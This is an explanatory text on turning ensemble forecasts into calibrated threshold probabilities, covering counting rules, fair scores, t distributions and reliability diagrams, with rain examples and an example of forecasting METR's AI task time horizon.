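# Turning disagreement among forecasts into calibrated probabilities of crossing a threshold

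## Ensembles, thresholds and calibrated probabilities

Ensemble forecasting means making several forecasts of the same quantity and using their differences to judge how uncertain the outcome is. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. Large weather centres began issuing ensemble forecasts in the early 1990s, and Mylne (2026), in *Probability forecasts*, describes ensembles as becoming core to some operational weather prediction systems. Climate scientists, economists and people who try to predict when technologies will advance also use sets of forecasts, though often with far fewer members.

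People who use an ensemble often want a single probability from it, such as the probability that tomorrow's rain will exceed 10 mm, the level above which they must act. Converting disagreeing forecasts into that probability requires assumptions, and the result may be badly wrong even when the forecasts are quite good.

### How to make an ensemble

Forecasters have four usual ways of producing members that differ.

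To perturb the starting conditions, a weather centre makes several very slightly altered versions of its best estimate of the atmosphere's present state and runs the same model from each. The World Meteorological Organization's *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting* (2012) give chaos as the reason, since an error in the starting state too small for a forecaster to notice can grow large some days later.

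*Varied parameters.* A model of the atmosphere contains parameters whose true values nobody knows exactly, such as the rate at which a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. Modellers change these parameters from run to run. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, calls the result a perturbed physics ensemble, and notes that each set of parameters can also be run with varied starting conditions to produce its own ensemble.

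*Different models.* Several research groups build their own models of the same system, and someone collects the output.

*Different forecasters.* Several people or teams each give a forecast, using whatever models, data and judgement they have.

How an ensemble is built affects what disagreement between its members can reveal. Fifty runs of one model from different starting points show how much the outcome depends on the starting point, but they all share that model's faults.

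### Spread and exceedance probability

Five forecasts of tomorrow's rain in one town might be 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 mm. Their mean is 10 mm. Their spread, or how much they differ from one another, is about 5.3 mm when measured by the standard deviation, the usual measure.

An exceedance probability is the stated probability that a quantity will be above a given threshold. If X is the rainfall, c the threshold and F(c) the stated probability that X is no higher than c, then

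Pr(X > c) = 1 − F(c).

*Basic ensemble Products*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), recommends stating uncertainty as the probability of an event, and notes that the threshold may be the level at which a user has to act. The simplest estimate of the probability is the share of members above the threshold. Two of the five rain forecasts are above 10 mm, so the estimate is 40%. This weights every member equally, which is reasonable if nothing known beforehand distinguishes one member from another (statisticians call such members exchangeable).

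METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes through 50%. It measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the AI system takes. A forecaster might ask for the probability that the best system's 50% time horizon will have reached 80 hours, or two working weeks, by 1 April 2028. This is a crossing probability, which is the stated probability that a quantity will have reached a threshold by a given date.

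### Levels at a date and dates of arrival

"Above the threshold on date t" and "threshold reached by date t" sound alike, but for most quantities they are different events. A river may flood on Friday and be back within its banks by Sunday. If X(t) is the level at time t and T is the first time the level reaches c, then a level at or above c on date t guarantees that T has already come. The reverse does not follow, and so

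Pr(X(t) ≥ c) ≤ Pr(T ≤ t).

ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* gives the example of an event with a 40% probability in one time interval and a 20% probability in the next. The probability that it happens in at least one of them can be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how the two intervals are related, and is 52% if they are independent. Because the two separate probabilities don't determine the combined one, the forecaster has to go back to the ensemble members and count those in which the event happens in either interval.

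If a quantity never falls, it stays at or above c once it reaches c, so its level on date t is at least c exactly when its arrival date is t or earlier. Total rainfall since midnight and a record score are examples. (Whether crossing means "above" or "at or above" the threshold matters only if the quantity lands exactly on it.) The time horizon of the best AI system so far also never falls, so we can describe an ensemble member either by the level it gives for a date or by the date on which it reaches c.

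Suppose the record is 20 hours on 1 October 2026, and five forecasters each assume steady exponential growth at a different rate. Reaching 80 hours takes two doublings. The rates are illustrative, though two have some basis in measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or roughly three months.

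| Assumed doubling time | Level on 1 April 2028 | Months until 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,280 hours | 6 |
| 5 months | 243 hours | 10 |
| 7 months | 119 hours | 14 |
| 12 months | 57 hours | 24 |
| 16 months | 44 hours | 32 |

Three of the five members are above 80 hours on 1 April 2028, and the same three reach that level within the eighteen months. Counting members therefore gives a probability of 60% for either event.

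The equivalence between arrival dates and levels holds for the events and for any method that only counts members, but the result of a method that uses the mean and the spread will depend on which description it starts from. The five arrival dates have a mean of about 17 months and a standard deviation of about 11 months. The five levels have a mean of about 348 hours, which is higher than four of the five members, and a standard deviation of about 527 hours, nearly all of it due to the fastest forecast. Fitting a normal curve to the dates gives a crossing probability of about 53%, while fitting one to the levels gives about 69%. The descriptions also differ in practice, because a forecaster who expects progress to stall at 60 hours can give a level for every date but can only give "never" as an arrival date.

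The equivalence also requires the measure to stay fixed, which it may not in the AI case. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March 2026 it corrected a further mistake in its calculations. A published record can therefore fall even though no system has become worse, so a forecast of a crossing should name the version of the measure that will be used to judge it. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so someone will have to build longer tasks before anybody can tell whether a system has reached the 80 hours in the example above.

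### Calibration, sharpness and two scores

One day of rain cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right, since the forecast allows for both outcomes, but we can check a long run of forecasts. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a method calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. For example, about 70% of the days with a stated 70% chance of rain turn out wet. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are. A forecast of 9 to 11 mm is sharper than one of 0 to 25 mm, and for a yes-or-no event, probabilities nearer to 0 or 100% are sharper. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before the outcome is known, while calibration also depends on the outcomes.

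Forecasters also use scores that respond to both properties at once. For yes-or-no events the standard choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities pᵢ and the outcomes oᵢ, where oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the forecast probabilities of more than 10 mm of rain on three days are 70%, 20% and 40%, and only the first and third days exceed 10 mm. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, so the Brier score is about 0.16. A forecast of 50% every day would have scored 0.25.

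The squaring is there for a reason. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. With a belief of 30%, stating 30% has an expected score of 0.21, while rounding down to "it won't happen" has an expected score of 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if it has this feature, that a forecaster does best in expectation by stating exactly what she believes. (They write the Brier score with the opposite sign and sum it over both outcomes, so their figures are −2 times the ones here.)

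The Brier score deals with one threshold at a time. To score a whole distribution, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. If F is the forecast distribution and x the outcome, then

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble there is an easier form:

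CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the members. The left-hand term is the average distance from the members to the outcome, and the right-hand term is half the average distance between members.

If 11 mm of rain falls in the earlier example, where the five forecasts were 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 mm, the distances from the members to the outcome are 7, 4, 2, 1 and 7 mm, which average 4.2 mm. The average distance between two members drawn with replacement is 5.28 mm, and half of that is 2.64 mm. The CRPS is therefore 4.2 − 2.64 = 1.56 mm. The integral gives the same answer. Its integrand at y = 10 mm is 0.36, which is the Brier penalty for giving a 40% chance of more than 10 mm on a day when more than 10 mm fell.

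The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast, which are millimetres here and would be months for an arrival date. For a single-valued forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so it can compare an ensemble directly with a single number. A single forecast of 10 mm would have scored 1 mm on this day, better than the ensemble. One day proves very little, though, so the comparison should rest on the average score over many days.

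### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose rain exceeds 10 mm on one day in ten, and a forecaster gives a 10% chance of this every morning without looking at the sky. Over the years her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are useless for deciding whether to act on a given day.

A colleague who does look at the sky says 40% on a fifth of all days and 2.5% on the rest. If it rains on 40% of the first group of days and 2.5% of the second, he is calibrated too, and the overall rate is still one day in ten. But his Brier score is 0.0675 and hers is 0.09. The difference is entirely due to his ability to tell which days are more likely to have rain.

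The same thing happens with full distributions. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) reports a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster knew μ and gave the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster, named after the long-run weather record of a place, ignored μ and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2.

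| | Ideal | Climatological |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 90% interval | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of that interval | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| CRPS | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Their intervals have almost the same coverage, but the climatological forecaster's are about 40% wider, which worsens its CRPS. Gneiting and colleagues use cases like this to derive the aim that most later work on ensembles adopts: "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Calibration comes first because narrow forecasts are easy to produce and do harm if outcomes keep falling outside them.

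### What could justify a stated 30%

A probability of 30% can't come from counting how many of five forecasts cross the threshold, because a share of five is always a multiple of 20%. It could come from fitting a curve to the forecasts, but then the result depends on which curve is chosen. For the five rain forecasts, counting gives 40%, while a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives 50%. We can't tell from the five forecasts alone which probability is better.

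A forecaster can test a 30% chance of rain by collecting the past days on which the same procedure gave 30% and seeing whether about three in ten were wet. WMO asks for this kind of check, over large samples, whenever a probability comes from a share of ensemble members, and warns that such a share is not a true Bayesian probability. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) reports that even after decades of improvement, ensembles still have systematic biases and the wrong amount of spread. A weather service can measure and correct these faults because it has a new forecast and a new outcome to compare every day.

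Forecasters of an AI milestone have a handful of ensemble members and very few past outcomes to compare them with. When five such forecasts disagree, what justifies a probability such as 30%?

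## Reading a probability directly from the members

If k of m members exceed a threshold, the estimated probability of exceeding it is k/m. Two of the five rain forecasts of 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 mm are above 10 mm, which gives a 40% chance of more than 10 mm. None is above 20 mm, so the rule gives a 0% chance of more than 20 mm, although five forecasts are hardly enough to rule out 21 mm of rain.

### When counting is justified

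Counting works if the outcome behaves like one more member. The members and the outcome must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same however we reorder them. In *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, Bröcker and Kantz (2011) use an urn to show that this is a weaker condition than independence. If someone draws red and blue balls without putting them back, each draw changes the chances for the next, so the draws are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because any two sequences with the same number of each colour are equally likely.

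If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, it has the same chance of exceeding the threshold as each of them. The share of members above the threshold, k/m, therefore equals that chance on average.

A simulation can meet this condition by construction. In *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, Grimit and Mass generated 10,000 fictional forecasts. For each one, they drew a mean and a spread, then drew both the members and the outcome from the normal distribution with that mean and spread.

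Real ensembles can fall short in two ways. First, their members may differ in ways the forecaster knows about. A forecaster who knows that one member usually runs warm, for example, should not count it the same as the others. Grimit and Mass also worked with two real eight-member ensembles for the Pacific Northwest, whose starting conditions came from different weather centres. The members had different biases, so Grimit and Mass corrected each one separately, using its errors over a 14-day period. Bröcker and Kantz leave ensembles of significantly different models out of their analysis. Ensembles that vary only the starting conditions do better, and Ferro, Richardson and Weigel consider their members exchangeable in most cases in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* (2008).

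The fraction of members above a threshold can also be wrong because the members are exchangeable with one another but the outcome is not exchangeable with them. Suppose temperatures in a very large ensemble have a standard deviation of 1 degree around the ensemble mean, while outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 degrees around it, and both are normal. About 16% of members are more than 1 degree above the mean, but 31% of outcomes are. For 2 degrees, the figures are 2.3% and 16%. Adding members only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

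### Why none of five does not mean 0%

Even when the condition holds, the share of members predicting heavy rain can be right on average but wrong at every value it takes. This happens, for example, when the true chance of heavy rain is 10% every day and the forecast has five members drawn independently from the correct distribution.

| Members above the threshold | Share of days | Stated probability | Actual frequency |
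|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 7% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 60% or more | 10% |

The stated probabilities average 10%, but the low ones are too low and the high ones too high. Richardson (2001) studied this effect in theory in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems* and concluded that nobody should expect reliable probabilities from an ensemble of about ten members, even if the distribution the members are drawn from is perfect.

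The ranks of the members suggest how large the correction should be. If the m members and the outcome are sorted by size, with no ties, there are (m + 1)! possible orders, and exchangeability makes them all equally likely. The outcome occupies any particular place in m! of them, so its probability of being there is m!/(m + 1)! = 1/(m + 1). It is therefore equally likely to fall below the lowest member, above the highest, or in any one gap between neighbours. With five members, it lands above all of them one time in six.

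If k members are above the threshold, k of the m + 1 gaps lie entirely above it, and the threshold itself falls inside one more. This suggests a probability between k/(m + 1) and (k + 1)/(m + 1). Splitting the divided gap in half gives

Pr(X > c) ≈ (k + ½)/(m + 1),

which is 8% for none of five and 42% for two of five. An older correction, Laplace's rule of succession, is (k + 1)/(m + 2). It follows from assuming, before seeing any members, that the underlying probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It gives 14% and 43%.

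These corrections are only rough guides. The rank argument describes where the outcome falls among the members, averaged over many occasions, which doesn't directly give the probability of crossing a threshold fixed beforehand. In the table above, the best forecast is 10% whatever the count. The corrected counts also don't depend on how far the threshold is from the members, so the five rain forecasts would give the same 8% chance of more than 20 mm as of more than 500 mm.

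### What few members cost

Richardson's analysis gives a simple formula for the effect of ensemble size on the Brier score. If the members are independent and the underlying probabilities are reliable, the expected score from counting m members is

BSₘ = (1 + 1/m) BS∞,

where BS∞ is the score of an infinitely large ensemble. Five members therefore cost 20%, ten cost 10% and fifty cost 2%. Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, shows that the CRPS follows the same formula when members and outcome are independent draws from one distribution. According to ECMWF, it also holds reasonably well for the centre's own ensemble, with up to 200 members, although that ensemble is not perfectly reliable.

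In the heavy-rain example, an infinite ensemble would give a probability of 10% every day and score 0.09. Counting five members scores 0.108, so always forecasting 10% does better than counting five members drawn from the correct distribution. The half-gap correction scores 0.107, slightly better than counting, while Laplace's rule scores 0.112, which is worse. If the true chance were 30%, counting would score 0.252, the half-gap correction 0.240 and Laplace's rule 0.235. The best correction depends on how common the event is, which a forecaster with no record of similar events has to guess.

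Ferro and colleagues also give a version that allows for dependence between members. If Q is the probability that a member forecasts the event and R is the probability that two different members both forecast it, then BSₘ = BS∞ + E(Q − R)/m. When members nearly always agree, R is close to Q and adding members barely changes the score.

Richardson found that for a rare and poorly predictable event, increasing the ensemble from 50 to 100 members hardly changes the Brier score but significantly benefits users who can protect themselves cheaply against a large loss.

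### Fair scores

When we compare small ensembles, the usual Brier score can also rank an overconfident ensemble above one that forecasts the event with the correct probability. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) gives the example of an event with a probability of 25% and an ensemble of one member. If the member is a random draw with the correct 25% chance of forecasting the event, its average Brier score is 3/8. If it never forecasts the event, its average score is 1/4, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

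We can see why from the expected score. If each of m independent members has probability p of forecasting the event, and the event's real probability is q, the expected Brier score of k/m is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + p(1 − p)/m.

The last term is the sampling variance of the count, which shrinks as p moves towards 0 or 1. Without that term, the whole expression would be smallest at p = q, as it is for a stated probability. When q = 25%, the best p is instead 0 for two members, 17% for four and 21% for eight.

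Ferro calls a score fair if an ensemble of random draws does best, in expectation, when the draws come from the same distribution as the outcome. The fair version of the Brier score subtracts an estimate of the sampling variance:

(k/m − o)² − k(m − k)/(m²(m − 1)),

where o is again the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The subtracted quantity has an expected value of exactly p(1 − p)/m, so it cancels the unwanted term. For two of five members and an event that happens, the ordinary score is 0.36 and the fair score is 0.30.

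Under a fair score, an ensemble with one of five members above the threshold scores 0 if the event doesn't happen, the same as an ensemble with none. Ferro shows that any fair score of this kind must score the two ensembles equally in this case, because otherwise a forecaster could gain by lowering the forecast chance of a rare event to zero.

The CRPS needs a similar correction. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary CRPS is best when two members are drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.38, four members from one with 0.63, or eight from one with 0.79. The fair version leaves out the pairing of each member with itself when it averages the distance between members. For the five rain forecasts, this raises the average distance from 5.28 to 6.6 mm and lowers the CRPS for an outcome of 11 mm from 1.56 to 0.90 mm.

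The correction is sometimes smaller. For two seasonal rainfall forecasts that Ferro examined, the fair scores were typically about 5% lower than the ordinary ones, and the forecasts ranked in the same order under both.

A fair score suits a modeller who wants to know whether the distribution behind the members is right, or who is comparing ensembles of different sizes, but not someone who will act on k/m itself, because the small number of members makes k/m less reliable. For this reason, the software described in scoringrules' guide *Ensemble forecasts* scores the members as they stand by default. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, also applies the ordinary Brier score to the shares of members, because the aim is to score an ensemble of a particular finite size.

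No useful fair score exists for a single forecast, and one may not exist for an ensemble whose members are dependent. Ferro finds a fair score for members with a known, constant correlation, but shows that for some other kinds of dependence the only fair scores are those that don't depend on the forecast at all. Estimating the correlation from the ensemble under test makes the score unfair. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) raises the same problem for neural networks trained to minimise the adjusted CRPS. If the members are dependent, the distances between them no longer measure the width of the underlying distribution.

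### Smoothing the members

Counting makes no use of how far members are from the threshold. One way to use that information is to replace each member with a small distribution centred on it, called a kernel, and average the results. With normal kernels of standard deviation h,

Pr(X > c) = (1/m) Σ [1 − Φ((c − xᵢ)/h)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If h is 3 mm, the 9 mm rain forecast contributes a 37% chance of more than 10 mm, where counting would give it none, and the 12 mm forecast contributes 75% instead of 100%. The average over all five is 46%.

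The result depends on h, and the members alone give little basis for choosing it. Roulston and Smith (2003), in *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles*, take the kernels from past forecast errors, a method they call dressing. They warn against counting the same error twice. The variance of the smoothed distribution is the variance of the members plus h², and the members' variance already reflects, for example, uncertainty in the starting conditions. If h also includes the error from that uncertainty, the distribution will be too wide.

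The alternative is to fit one distribution to all the members. A normal distribution needs only a mean and a standard deviation, so it works well with a small ensemble if its shape is right. It suits rain poorly because it allows negative amounts, and the normal curve fitted to the five rain forecasts gives a 3% chance of negative rainfall.

### Allowing for an uncertain mean and spread

Even if the normal shape is right, a few members give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. The usual shortcut, called a plug-in estimate, puts these sample values into a normal curve as if they were the true values. The forecast distribution should be wider to allow for the uncertainty in both.

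Let the members x₁, …, xₘ and the outcome y be independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ². The members are exchangeable but not independent from the forecaster's point of view, because each one the forecaster sees changes what to expect of the next. Let x̄ be the mean of the members and S their standard deviation, with divisor m − 1.

The outcome y varies around μ with variance σ², and the ensemble mean x̄ varies around μ with variance σ²/m. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the error of the ensemble mean, y − x̄, is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²(1 + 1/m).

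We still don't know σ. For normal draws, (m − 1)S²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom and is independent of y − x̄. Dividing the error by its estimated standard deviation makes σ cancel:

T = (y − x̄) / (S√(1 + 1/m)).

This is a standard normal variable divided by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom, which is the definition of a t variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Rearranging gives the predictive distribution

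y = x̄ + S√(1 + 1/m) · T.

The square root accounts for uncertainty in the mean, and the heavier tails of the t distribution account for uncertainty in the spread. Bayesian inference with the standard uninformative prior for μ and σ gives the same distribution. In *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*, Jewson and Hawkins (2018) fit a plug-in normal distribution to climate models and say that an objective Bayesian fit would give a t distribution instead.

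With three members, thresholds one and two S above the mean correspond to T = 1/√(4/3) ≈ 0.87 and T ≈ 1.73. For two degrees of freedom, the probability of exceeding t is ½ − t/(2√(2 + t²)), which gives about 24% and 11% for these thresholds. The plug-in normal gives 16% and 2.3%, understating the probability at the higher threshold by a factor of nearly five.

| Members | More than one S above the mean | More than two S above the mean |
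|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 21% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 16% | 2.7% |
| Plug-in normal, any number | 16% | 2.3% |

The choice of method matters most for thresholds beyond the highest member, as the five rain forecasts show.

| Method | More than 10 mm | More than 20 mm | More than 30 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| (k + ½)/(m + 1) | 42% | 8% | 8% |
| Kernels, h = 3 mm | 46% | 5% | under 0.01% |
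| Plug-in normal | 50% | 3% | 0.01% |
| t distribution | 50% | 8% | 1.3% |

All five methods give between 40% and 50% for 10 mm. For 30 mm, the plug-in normal and the t distribution differ by a factor of more than 100, and we can't tell from the forecasts which is closer. The t distribution is exact if its assumptions hold, but its extra width comes only from the small number of members. It doesn't account for a bias that all members share.

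A small ensemble may even estimate the mean too poorly to be worth using. Jewson and Hawkins report simulations with ten independent climate models. When the real change was less than about 0.74 times the uncertainty around it, predicting no change gave a lower mean squared error than using the ensemble. When the real change was between about 0.74 and 2 times the uncertainty, shrinking the predicted change towards zero gave the lowest error.

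Small ensembles are also at a disadvantage when their fitted curves are evaluated with the ignorance score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability density at the actual outcome. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) finds that the standard score favours biased or merely climatological ensembles with many members over unbiased ones with few, and derives a correction that removes the effect of ensemble size.

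### How well spread predicts error

All the fitted distributions assume that a wide ensemble means a less certain outcome. A low correlation between each day's spread and the size of that day's error does not disprove this, because the correlation can be low even when the ensemble is perfect.

Suppose an ensemble has so many members that it gives the true standard deviation σ on each day. The error of its mean is then σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the size of the error is σ|Z|. On a day with a large σ the error may still happen to be small. Since the average of |Z| is √(2/π), the correlation between σ and the size of the error works out as

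√(2/π) · sd(σ) / √(E[σ²] − (2/π)E[σ]²).

If σ is the same every day, the correlation is zero, even though the ensemble's spread correctly reflects the uncertainty each time. As σ varies more from day to day, the correlation rises, but it cannot exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80. Grimit and Mass put the usual standard deviation of the logarithm of σ in real ensembles at 0.3 to 0.5. If σ is log-normal, the formula gives correlations of 0.36 to 0.53 for that range. In the weather studies they list, correlations generally stay below 0.6 to 0.7.

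Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, conclude that spread is most useful for predicting error when it is much larger or much smaller than usual for the place. The correlation between spread and error should therefore be higher where spread varies more from day to day. They found this geographical pattern in the operational ensemble of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction.

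The simulation by Grimit and Mass gives some idea of the possible gain. They used a perfect 50-member ensemble to forecast the distribution of its own error, and compared this with always forecasting the long-run distribution of errors. With a spread variability of 0.5, the ensemble improved the CRPS by 6%. Grouping past errors by ensemble variance and using those from the matching group improved it by 3%.

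Grouping forecasts with a similar S also tests the spread better than comparing each forecast's spread with its own error, which is only one draw from a distribution. Over a large group, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should be close to (1 + 1/m) times the average S². Each group needs many past cases, though, and forecasters with few members often have few past cases as well.

Correcting the average spread may also discard useful information. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examines temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River. Postprocessing could make the match between spread and error as reliable as in a perfect ensemble, but it lost some of the potential information in how the spread varied.

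### Disagreement and uncertainty in economic surveys

Economists face a similar problem when they use disagreement among professional forecasters to measure uncertainty about inflation or growth. They have an advantage over most users of ensembles because some surveys ask each forecaster for a probability distribution as well as a best guess.

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used a quarterly US survey to compare the standard deviation of the best guesses across forecasters with the standard deviations of the individual forecasters' own distributions. Disagreement tended to understate uncertainty, because forecasters could agree closely on a number while each was quite unsure of it.

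The law of total variance shows what disagreement leaves out. Suppose forecaster i gives a distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and we average the m distributions with equal weights. The variance of the combined distribution is

(1/m) Σ σᵢ² + (1/m) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The left-hand sum is the average uncertainty within forecasters, and the right-hand sum is the disagreement between them. If three economists expect inflation of 2%, 2.5% and 3%, and each gives a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the within-forecaster part is 1 and the between-forecaster part is about 0.17. The combined standard deviation is 1.08 points. Someone who saw only the best guesses would calculate 0.41.

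Kernel smoothing has the same structure, with h² as the within-forecaster part. But the five AI arrival dates in the earlier example have only a between-forecaster part, because each date assumes a single growth rate and allows for no error in that rate.

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, explain when disagreement is a reasonable substitute for uncertainty. They split each forecaster's error into a part peculiar to that forecaster and a common part caused by shocks to the whole economy. An unexpected oil shock next year, for example, would make every inflation forecast wrong in the same direction, but it has no effect on how far those forecasts differ today. Total uncertainty is therefore disagreement plus the variance that forecasters expect from the common shocks. In stable times and over short horizons that variance is small, so disagreement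 is a fairly good guide to uncertainty. Over long horizons or in unstable times it can be a poor one, and Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the distributions that US forecasters gave.

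## Testing whether stated probabilities are calibrated

Perfect calibration means that, on every occasion, the forecast distribution matches the distribution the outcome is drawn from. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, point out that nobody can check this directly, because each occasion has only one outcome. Every test therefore pools many occasions and can miss errors that cancel out across them.

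### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots how often an event happened against the probability stated for it. To make one for rain, a forecaster groups the days by their stated chance of rain and plots the share of wet days in each group. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than stated.

Counting five members gives only six possible probabilities, so the forecaster can group days by their exact probability. A fitted curve may give 68.3% one day and 71.9% the next and never repeat a value, so the forecaster has to sort the probabilities into bins. The diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, nine, ten and eleven equal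 bins gave three drastically different diagrams. With ten bins, the average bin holds fewer than nine forecasts, so one more wet day can move a point by over 11 percentage points.

Their alternative, CORP, sets the bins from the data. It assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, and it uses isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing frequencies that best fit the outcomes. The algorithm sorts the forecasts by stated probability and gives each a starting frequency of 0 or 100%, depending on its outcome. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives them the average of their outcomes, until no such pair remains.

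| Stated probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| After merging 20% and 30% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| After merging 50% as well | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The forecasts of 20%, 30% and 50% end up in one bin, in which the event happened one time in three. By the same procedure, at Niamey it rained on 12.5% of the days when ECMWF's ensemble gave a 17% to 38% chance of rain, and on 48% of the days when the ensemble gave a 40% to 81% chance.

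Even a calibrated forecaster's points will miss the diagonal by chance. To show by how much, Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes as if the stated probabilities were correct, redraw the diagram many times, and shade the range that holds 90% of the results at each point. A curve outside the shaded band is evidence of miscalibration. This method assumes that the forecast cases are independent, or at least exchangeable, so the band will be too narrow if wet days come in runs.

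Reliability diagrams also average over everything except the stated probability. If events given a 70% probability happen 80% of the time in summer and 60% of the time in winter, and each season has the same number of these forecasts, the point for 70% lies exactly on the diagonal. The forecaster would have to draw a separate diagram for each season to find the error, with half as many outcomes in each.

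### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates them. Suppose the forecaster stated probability pⱼ on nⱼ of n occasions, the event happened on a share fⱼ of those, and it happened on a share f̄ of all occasions. Then

BS = (1/n) Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − pⱼ)² − (1/n) Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄).

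The terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram, so a low value is good. Resolution is high if the event's frequency differs a lot between groups. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

The formula follows from the mean squared error within each group, which is (fⱼ − pⱼ)² + fⱼ(1 − fⱼ), the squared miscalibration plus the variance of the outcomes. By the law of total variance, the average of fⱼ(1 − fⱼ) over the groups is f̄(1 − f̄) minus the resolution, which is the variance of the fⱼ between groups.

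Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts of more than 10 mm of rain.

| Stated probability | Days | Days above 10 mm | Observed frequency | Part of reliability | Part of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.0050 | 0.0113 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0 | 0.0008 |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.0045 | 0.0180 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.0095 | 0.0300 |

Uncertainty is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, so the Brier score is 0.0095 − 0.0300 + 0.2275 = 0.2070. If the forecaster had stated 20%, 40% and 65% instead, the score would have been 0.1975. The earlier forecaster who said 10% every morning and her colleague who looked at the sky both have a reliability of zero, but her resolution is zero and his is 0.0225.

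Some of the measured 0.0095 is due to chance. Even if all the stated probabilities were correct, the expected reliability term would be (1/n) Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), or 0.0049 in this example. Each extra group adds to this sum, so a calibrated forecaster with a short record and many groups can look badly calibrated.

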